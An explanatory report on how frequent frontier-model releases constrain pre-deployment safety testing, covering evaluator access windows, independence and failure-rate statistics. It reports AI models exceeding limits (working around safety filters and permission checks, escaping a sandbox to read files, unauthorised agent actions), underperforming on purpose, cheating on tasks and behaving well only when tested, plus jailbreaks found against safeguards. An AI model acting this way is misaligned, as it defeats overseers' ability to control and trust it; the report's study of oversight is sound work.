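# How fast release cadence limits the depth of pre-deployment safety evaluation

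## What is tested before an AI model is released, and who decides?

Pre-deployment safety evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour before its developer releases it. It matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make these models and replace their strongest ones every few months. That interval, the release cadence, limits how long anyone can study one model before the next one needs testing. The developer does most of the testing and decides whether to release the model. Outside bodies do the rest of the testing, nearly always because the developer has agreed to let them.

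### From training to release

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, after the usual stages of training. In pretraining, a long and expensive run, the model learns from a huge body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions, uses tools and behaves roughly as the company wants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and safeguards, gives June 2026 as the end of its training data. All testing of the finished model therefore had to happen in the three months, at most, between that date and the launch.

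During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) at a given moment. Testers can start on an early checkpoint while training continues. Later training may change the model, so Anthropic tests several checkpoints and bases its final risk judgement on both the release candidate and the trend across the checkpoints before it. Anthropic also makes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that testers can see what the model can do when it does not refuse.

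A developer's own staff and systems usually have access to a model before the public does, which is called internal deployment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during prerelease testing, the company's engineers were using the successor to Mythos 5.1 for large software migrations. Internal use also serves as a test: by monitoring it, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety filters and broken permission checks, in fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored outputs.

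Using a model internally before release is also a risk, since a misbehaving model could do damage inside the company before anyone outside has examined it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites this risk in arguing against the older practice of giving outsiders only the final checkpoint, shortly before launch. OpenAI now runs one check earlier, an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra.

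The developer sets the launch date and can move it, though customers are waiting and rivals are launching too. It has less control over how long training takes, because a run can fail or a test can reveal a fault that requires another round of post-training. Tests that need the finished model have to fit between the end of training and the launch. If the launch date holds, every day that training overruns leaves one less day for those tests.

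### Three kinds of test

Capability tests measure what a model can do in fields where ability itself is dangerous, chiefly biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the automation of AI research. Anthropic, for example, uses two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon.

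Specialists worked through attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. In automated tests, which are quicker to run, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats scores above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.58 on a virology quiz with images, against an expert average of 0.221. In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a language-model specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the general microbiologists', which suggests that the model compensated for most of the difference in expertise.

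Safeguard tests measure whether the protections around a model hold against people who want to misuse it. These protections include training the model to refuse harmful requests and running classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Testers attack them with jailbreaks, which are prompts or other tricks that get a model to comply anyway. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 have identical weights, so the same capability results apply to both. Fable goes to the general public with stricter safeguards, so the safeguards must be tested separately. Anthropic found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. OpenAI reruns the jailbreaks that worked on earlier models, then runs new rounds of automated attacks.

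Alignment tests check whether a model acts against its instructions when it has the chance, for instance by exceeding its permissions or lying about finished work. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in simulation, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Unplanned incidents during testing can also be revealing. While an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

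### What a test result can show

A model given a plain question and no tools often performs worse than it could. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools or further training. It takes skill and time, and it requires trade-offs. For example, refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's results in several biology tests, so Anthropic took some of its scores from an earlier helpful-only checkpoint. That checkpoint refused less often, but it still sometimes refused, and it was not the model Anthropic released.

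Small changes in method also affect scores. When Anthropic updated the software for the virology quiz, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. The company does not consider differences of that size meaningful. That seems right, and it is a reason to distrust comparisons between successive models that rest on small differences in score.

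Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but failing shows only that the testers did not get it to succeed with the methods and hours they had. Further elicitation can raise the best result found but never lower it, so a rushed capability test tends to make the model look safer than it is.

Rare behaviour takes many tries to detect. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, which reaches 95% only after about 30,000 tries.

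A test may also fail to measure the right thing. Anthropic plans to retire a test in which models design DNA fragments to slip past the screening of gene-synthesis companies, because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically. It called the result of another test, on running influence campaigns, inconclusive. The model's score fell in a worrying range, but the targets were simulated people and the test had become too easy to separate strong models from weaker ones. Evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognises a probable test, can also distort results if the model then behaves differently. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without detection, though the company says its evidence so far comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

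### Who does the testing

Anthropic's staff ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1, and outside organisations contributed in particular areas. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped build several of the virology tests. METR, a research non-profit, measures how far models can work autonomously and speed up AI research. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer.

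These external evaluators depend on agreements with the companies they assess. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, using remote access and some information from Anthropic. Its observations date from 23 September and concern an early checkpoint of the model, which was released on 9 November. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. The terms of this arrangement are disclosed, but it falls short of an independent audit.

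In September 2026, frontier developers committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the access fell well short of what OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

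Six US companies also signed a White House accord of voluntary commitments on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Huo (2026), reporting for the US broadcaster NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many open questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

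Governments also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, does so by agreement with developers. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks among the centre's tasks. In June 2026, when the centre was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that it had new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft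 and xAI.

It is unclear how independent the centre will remain. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an account of staff being asked to report informally to a White House office.

Hacking ability is tested separately, under a classified process. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) lets developers voluntarily give the government access to the models of greatest concern for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order expressly creates no licence or preclearance requirement. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a threshold with no public definition.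 *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises the order for letting the same official set the standard and apply it. The administration finalised the tests in August, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). A month later, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found that the administration had still not published the framework.

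The scheme may affect release schedules even if it is voluntary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their timelines should allow for the 30 days. The government can also intervene more forcefully. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after their release, following an export-control directive recorded in Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

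### From results to a decision

A developer's safety framework is its written procedure for deciding what to do based on test results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one. Typically, the company describes how a model could cause severe harm and sets a threshold, the level of capability at which that harm becomes possible. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the company must have matching safeguards in place before release, so the threshold works as a release gate. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

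A developer can still release a model that reaches a threshold. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for a model at its "High" level, and also during development for a model at "Critical". GPT-6 Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026 with stronger protections.

A developer can also skip the measurement and assume that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1 because it found it hard to say with confidence whether the model had passed its lower biological and chemical threshold, and it applied the corresponding safeguards. This approach saves testing time but relies more heavily on the safeguards. The company concluded that the model fell short of the higher threshold, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only experts would catch. People at the company decided by weighing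 the evidence, including outside testers' findings, rather than by relying on a single score.

California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice define measurable tiers of risk. Under both, developers still set the thresholds for their own models.

The public sees the evidence in the system card, which the company publishes alongside the model. The card for Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers capabilities, safeguards, alignment and the reasoning behind the company's risk findings, including its doubts about particular tests. But the company wrote the card about its own product, and outsiders can read it only after the release decision. Cards can also change after launch. OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment evaluations to the GPT-6 Astra card almost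 three weeks later.

Everything described here has to happen between the point when a model is good enough to test and its planned release date. If that date is fixed, the developer has to limit testing to fit, and the question is how much safety evidence it can still gather. Chip companies worked under similar pressure for decades, with product dates set far ahead and faults that were very expensive to fix after the chips shipped. They did not always meet those dates, but they ran long verification efforts alongside design work, so their record can help show which kinds of testing can be done in depth without delaying a release.

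## How often are models replaced, and how long do evaluators get?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and took 14 months to follow it with GPT-4o. By 2026 it was releasing a new version about every two months, and Anthropic kept a similar pace. Less is publicly known about how long external evaluators get. Most published access windows, the periods in which an evaluator could test a model before release, run from three working days to three weeks.

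### Release dates

OpenAI's releases sped up in stages. The company released o1-preview in September 2024, four months after GPT-4o, followed by GPT-4.5 in February 2025, o3 in April and GPT-5 on 7 August. GPT-6 Astra came 392 days after GPT-5, and OpenAI released six numbered versions in between, so the average gap was 56 days. The table shows the sequence since GPT-5. Its autumn 2025 dates come from DrMBL's *GPT-5.6 Release Preview* and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*.

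| Developer | Model | Release | Gap since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | about 2 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 2 months, with GPT-5.4 in between |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | about 2 months |
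| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 69 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 61 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 63 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 days |
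| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 days |

The gaps between Anthropic's releases in the table average 68 days and have not clearly shortened over these 13 months. They would be shorter if the table included every Opus model. Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May 2026, only 12 days before Fable 5. But Anthropic judged that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did not advance its capability frontier, so it could partly rely on results from the stronger Mythos Preview when assessing whether the two Opus models could automate AI research. Mythos 5 did advance the frontier, so Anthropic had to evaluate it directly.

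Google DeepMind has left more time between generations. Outside groups were testing Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro by the start of April 2025 and followed it with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, more than seven months later. Gemini 4 was out by December 2026. The real gaps are shorter because the company also released interim versions such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

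It isn't always clear which day counts as the release. Only selected partners received Mythos Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to "trusted partners" on 26 June, as R&D World reported, and released it more widely on 9 July, according to Callahan's *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*. Counting to the wider release instead of the first adds 13 days to the access window, which could double a short one. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, then to paying users over the following days. Fable 5, which Anthropic suspended soon after launch, returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

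An external evaluator that works with several developers has to keep up with all of their releases. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out within 30 days in late 2025. In June 2026, METR's findings on Mythos 5 and on GPT-5.6 Sol came out 17 days apart. Even if each developer slowed down a little, an evaluator with one small team could have two or three models to test at once.

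### Published access windows

Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* compiles the disclosed testing windows for models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. Chen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, then spot-checked and corrected its work. Anthropic's system cards confirm his figures for the UK AI Security Institute's work on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and METR confirms that it received GPT-5 four weeks before release.

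The UK institute was still testing Fable 5's safeguards when the model launched in summer 2026, and it described its findings as interim results from a "compressed testing window". That autumn, it had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Disclosed time | Source |
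|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Chen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Chen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week for most of the work | Chen |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Chen |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks of evaluation | Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute | access 7 days before launch | Chen |
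| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | US centre (CAISI) | one week | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US centre (CAISI) | one week | Chen |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Chen |
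| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | UK institute | a few hours, then about two more days, for the safeguard results reported at launch | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK institute | none before release | Ticong |

The table lists only some models. Outside evaluators may have tested a model that is missing, and its developer may have disclosed how long they had.

Some evaluation windows grew while others shrank. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025, while OpenAI was releasing models faster. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from about a week in autumn 2025 to three working days in February 2026, and then to nothing for one release in September. These figures cover different kinds of test, so the comparison is rough. For Fable 5, for instance, the two or three days in the table cover only the institute's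 attacks on the safeguards, but it also tested early checkpoints of the underlying model for hacking ability.

How much of a release cycle does such a window take up? Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 73 days apart, a period with 53 weekdays if public holidays count as working days. The UK institute tested Opus 4.6 on three of them:

3 ÷ 53 ≈ 6%

Twenty business days, which the EU's Code of Practice calls appropriate for most such evaluations, would have taken up 38% of the 53 days. But Anthropic was still training Opus 4.6 for part of that time, so nobody could have tested it for the whole period. The earliest outside access with a published date is Apollo Research's, which began on Saturday 24 January, 12 days before launch. That left eight weekdays, and the institute's three days come to 38% of them. If no usable checkpoint existed before late January, a much longer test would have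 meant launching later.

Anthropic has provided some access much earlier. METR made its observations on Mythos 5.2 only 22 days after Mythos 5.1 came out and 47 days before Mythos 5.2 did. So a two-month release cycle can leave several weeks for outside testing if the developer shares an early checkpoint and the evaluator is willing to work on an unfinished model.

### What the figures leave out

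Most evaluation windows have not been made public. Chen included only models with a specific or approximate duration, and he warns that they may not represent the industry. The sample could be biased toward either long or short windows. Developers may be more willing to publish a window they are proud of, while evaluators have a reason to mention a short one because it explains the limits of their results.

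It is particularly hard to tell how long Google gives its evaluators. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the company reported only that external groups had access for "a number of weeks". In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Google's term for a system card. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. Mowshowitz later complained in his newsletter, thezvi, that Google did not name the outside organisations that had tested Gemini 3. Without those names, outsiders cannot ask the testers how long they had.

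Some otherwise detailed accounts also omit how long the evaluation lasted. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI provided the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk, but its summary does not give the number of days. METR had deeper access than evaluators had for many models in the table, yet it still did not get a robust measure of the model's abilities. The model cheated so often that METR's estimate of the length of software task it could complete half the time was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

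Published figures for how long evaluators get can refer to different things. For GPT-5, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and the model launched on 7 August. The evaluation took three weeks and METR had access for at most four, but public information doesn't show whether access continued until launch. For o3, OpenAI and METR gave different lengths for what appears to be the same work. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the UK institute received a snapshot seven days before launch, but a paper by Stein and colleagues, cited by Chen, put the institute's time at less than a week. Anthropic called the arrangement "fairly short notice".

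Calendar days also overstate the time evaluators get. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April 2026, but these included a weekend, leaving at most six working days to assess two checkpoints. Evaluators also have to connect their software to the model, check that their tests work on it and write up their findings. The developer may then need time to review the text.

The checkpoint may also change between evaluation and release. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released. The UK institute tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.5, and Anthropic found that the final model refused harmless requests somewhat less often and mentioned being tested somewhat more. Anthropic saw no significant change in sabotage-related behaviour and expected the institute's tests to give the same result on the final model. For Opus 4.6, the institute later confirmed that its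 findings appeared to hold for the released version. An early checkpoint can therefore be a good substitute, but confirming this requires access to the final model.

Anthropic's own testers also gain time by testing an early version, though this can leave little or no time with the finished model. They ran their expert attack exercises and studies with human participants on an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.5 because those tests took longer, then compared automated scores to confirm that the released model performed similarly.

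### What testers told the press

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3, compared with six months for GPT-4 (summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). People involved said that testing had become less thorough and lacked resources, and sources said that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI had also committed to specialised misuse tests, which require custom data and further training of the model, but had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models.

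A former technical employee criticised the testing of checkpoints that OpenAI later changed. The company replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The contrast between six months and a few days is probably overstated. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before release, but it never published how long each of them had the model. The six months may describe the whole testing campaign rather than one tester's access. METR had between 15 days and three weeks with o3, so not every evaluator had only a few days. The sources may well have been describing other testers, though, and testing time may still have fallen between GPT-4 and o3, even if by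 less than reported.

Fifteen months later, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported similar complaints from across the field. Some testers said in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also said that researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that this connection was rate-limited, accepting only so many requests in a given period. Researchers soon reached the cap and could not run large or thorough evaluations before launch.

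A shared cap on daily tasks can limit an evaluation more than the length of the access window. Suppose an evaluator wants to run the 30,000 or so tasks needed to detect a one-in-10,000 behaviour. If the connection allows 2,000 tasks a day, one evaluator needs 15 days. If four evaluators share it equally, each needs 60 days, which is longer than the average gap between OpenAI's recent releases. Raising the cap could then help more than another week of access.

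Money is also a constraint. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a hacking benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal's team would have to compete with governments to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, a cost that a longer access window would not reduce.

### Is release cadence the cause?

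Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes short evaluation windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to evaluators' reliance on voluntary access. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," Chan told Axios, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. This makes it harder for evaluators to refuse a short window, demand a higher usage cap or publish a complaint.

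The dates give this explanation some support. Evaluators sometimes had more time after a shorter gap between releases, which should not happen if cadence alone set the length of the windows. The UK institute had eight days with Opus 4.5, which came 56 days after Sonnet 4.5, but only three working days with Opus 4.6, which came after a 73-day gap. METR had six days with o1-preview, which came four months after GPT-4o, but two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in the same month as GPT-5.1. GPT-5 had the longest window in the table even though 2025 was a fast year.

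Mythos 5.1 is the clearest case, because the UK institute got no time with it even though it followed the longest gap in Anthropic's recent record, 84 days. The institute had worked with Anthropic on earlier models, sometimes at several stages of development. A few weeks before the launch, it had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its hacking tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. Neither side has explained the decision, so it would be wrong to assume that the report caused it. But a lack of time seems an unlikely explanation, since other outside partners tested the model.

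Evaluators can also depend on developers for access and for permission to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says it changed no conclusions. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR receives model access and free usage from several of the companies whose models it assesses.

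Still, these comparisons involve a handful of models, and the evaluators were not all doing the same work. Cadence may also matter in ways the comparisons do not capture. The people who spoke to the Financial Times attributed OpenAI's haste to competition with its rivals, which may lead a company both to release models often and to give outside evaluators little time. An evaluator facing several launches in a month may also have too few staff to use a longer window.

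Evaluators have the least time for tests that need the finished product, because safeguards often change until shortly before launch. In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The UK institute tested the final launch version, but it could not have had that version for long. The institute found a jailbreak that worked on single questions in a few hours and extended it to some longer tasks in about two more days. It was still trying to make the attack reliable when the model was released.

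The same difficulty arose with GPT-5.5 two months earlier. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of forbidden requests, after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its own external testing confirmed the repair. But each repair creates a new version to test, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that the institute could not verify the final configuration.

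The two explanations therefore apply to different tests. For tests that evaluators can run on an early checkpoint, a cycle of about two months appears to leave room for several weeks of work, and the developer's choices about access probably explain most of the shortfall. These tests also take more than days. After a preliminary look at Mythos 5, METR said a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. For tests of the final model and its safeguards, the schedule limits evaluators more than access does. A legal right of access would not help much with these tests unless the developer also finished the product earlier or moved the launch.

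## How long does a thorough evaluation take?

Whether three weeks is a short time to test a model depends on how much work the evaluation involves and how much of it can be done in parallel. Automated comparisons with an older model take days. Two published standards suggest about a month for a substantially new model. Even a month is too short to answer some questions, such as whether a model fails once in a million long tasks.

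### The steps of an evaluation

The table divides an evaluation into nine steps. In practice they overlap, and evaluators often have to return to an earlier one.

| Step | What it involves | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing access | Settling which versions of the model the evaluator gets and what it may publish | Standard terms; extra computers do nothing |
| Connecting tools | Linking the evaluator's software to the model and building a sandbox | More engineers, up to a point |
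| Adapting tasks | Replacing tasks that have become too easy or do not suit the model | More staff who know the field |
| Elicitation | Trying prompts, tools and further training, then revising them | More staff, if they try different approaches; successive rounds still take time |
| Running | Collecting the final results | More computers |
| Reading transcripts | Checking the record of what the model did | More staff and automated screening |
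| Repeating failed runs | Finding out why runs broke and doing them again | Engineers for the diagnosis, computers for the reruns |
| Writing up | Turning results into a judgement about risk | More staff, slightly |
| Developer's response | Checking the report for secrets, answering questions, repairing faults | Only the developer can shorten it |

An evaluator can lose days before testing starts. SecureBio asks developers for a snapshot as close as possible to the product they will release, and for versions without safety filters or safety training. The developer has to prepare and protect each version, since a model that never refuses would be valuable to an attacker. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the employees who know how to do this may have no time for it. The paper suggests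 following a common standard, so the two sides have less to negotiate, and appointing one person at the company to coordinate the work.

Connecting tools takes longer when the model acts as an agent, working through many steps by itself. The evaluator then needs scaffolding, software that passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from a group of government institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists scaffolding, sandbox configuration and agent reliability as extra work in such tests. A mistake in any of them can make a model look less capable than it is.

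Elicitation is hard to speed up because each round depends on the last. Suppose an evaluator runs eight-hour tasks overnight, then spends the next day reading the results and improving the prompts. Ten rounds would take ten working days, even with more computers. A second team could explore a different approach at the same time, but it would face the same delay between rounds.

Elicitation also has no natural end. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that outside users keep finding better prompts and tools after a release. An ability testers could not draw out at launch may become accessible months later. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) suggests leaving a safety margin for this or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

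Evaluators have to read transcripts because a score does not show why a run failed. The model may have lacked the ability or refused the task, or the software may have crashed. At ten minutes each, 30,000 transcripts would take one person 5,000 hours, or 125 working weeks, so evaluators screen most of them with software and read only a selection themselves.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outside assessors who rerun a developer's test using its documented procedure sometimes find errors in how the developer implemented it, or find that small changes in a prompt alter the result. Thorough replication takes substantial time and computing power, so assessors more often repeat only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

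After writing its report, the evaluator has to wait for the developer. SecureBio sends its reports to developers before publication so that they can identify confidential business information, but developers may not remove unfavourable findings. The Forum recommends that outsiders reviewing a company's whole argument for a model's safety have several rounds of exchange with the developer. If something has to be repaired at this stage, the evaluator must return to some of the earlier steps.

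### Why more computers help only part of the way

A simple formula separates the work that computers can speed up from the work they cannot:

T = S + N·t/k

T is the total elapsed time. S is the time for work that must happen in sequence, such as negotiation, successive rounds of elicitation and the developer's response. N is the number of runs, t is the time per run, and k is the number of runs that can happen in parallel.

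Suppose the sequential work takes 12 days and the evaluator needs 1,000 runs of eight hours each, with 100 running in parallel. The runs take 80 hours, or 3.3 days, so the whole evaluation takes 15.3 days. Halving the sequential work would save six days, while doubling the number of parallel runs would save less than two.

Raising k above N doesn't shorten the evaluation, because all N runs are already under way when k equals N. The shortest possible evaluation therefore takes S + t. The developer's rate limits often cap k as well.

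An evaluation takes longer than the formula's estimate if some runs fail for technical reasons. If a fifth fail, the evaluator needs 1,250 attempts to get 1,000 usable results. S also grows, because someone has to find the fault before the repeats can start.

### How many runs does a rare failure need?

The chance of seeing at least one failure of rate p in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Detecting a rare failure, such as the one-in-10,000 behaviour discussed earlier, can therefore require so many runs that they take longer than the rest of the evaluation.

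Testers usually have the reverse problem. They have seen no failures in n runs and want to know how high the failure rate could still be. The standard approach is to find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn must be about 3, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, evaluators need about 30,000 runs without a failure to put a 95% upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate. If each run takes eight hours and 500 run in parallel, the total is 30,000 × 8 ÷ 500 = 480 hours, or 20 days of continuous running. The table shows how the time grows as the bound gets stricter.

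| 95% upper bound | Clean runs needed | Time for 5-minute runs, 500 in parallel | Time for 8-hour runs, 500 in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 minutes | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 hours | 20 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | about 2 days | 200 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | about 3 weeks | about 5.5 years |

Even a brief access window is long enough to establish a strict bound on the failure rate in short conversations, but not in long tasks. A bound of 1 in 10,000 may also be too weak. If people use a model 10 million times a day, that rate would mean 1,000 failures a day. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but 30,000 runs without a failure cannot establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million such runs, or about 55 years at the same speed.

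A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so testers would need about 47,000 runs to support the same claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the developer fixes the fault instead, testers would, strictly speaking, have to restart the count from zero.

The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. If automated screening catches only half of them, 30,000 runs with no detected failures support a bound of 1 in 5,000 on the failure rate.

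Similar runs weaken the bound much further. If the 30,000 runs consist of 300 tasks repeated 100 times each, and each task either always triggers the failure or never does, the repeats add no information. The testers then effectively have 300 runs and a bound of 1 in 100.

Most real cases fall between that extreme and full independence. Survey statisticians use a rough correction, dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per task and ρ measures how similar the repeats are, from 0 to 1. With 100 repeats and a ρ of only 0.1, the 30,000 runs count as about 2,750 independent runs, and the bound is about 1 in 900. More varied tasks would tighten the bound, but writing them takes skilled people as well as computers.

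The bound also applies only to the kinds of use that the tests represent. If 1% of real use is unlike anything in the tests, the clean runs do not measure how often the model fails there. In the worst case, the model always fails on that 1%, and its overall failure rate is about 1 in 100 however many runs the testers add. Attackers are especially difficult to account for because they do not choose prompts at random. A jailbreak may be extremely rare among ordinary requests and still work almost every time for someone who knows it.

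Evaluation awareness creates a similar problem. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could behave well only when it recognises a test. Tests of such a model would not show how it behaves in real use, and running more of them would not make the bound more reliable.

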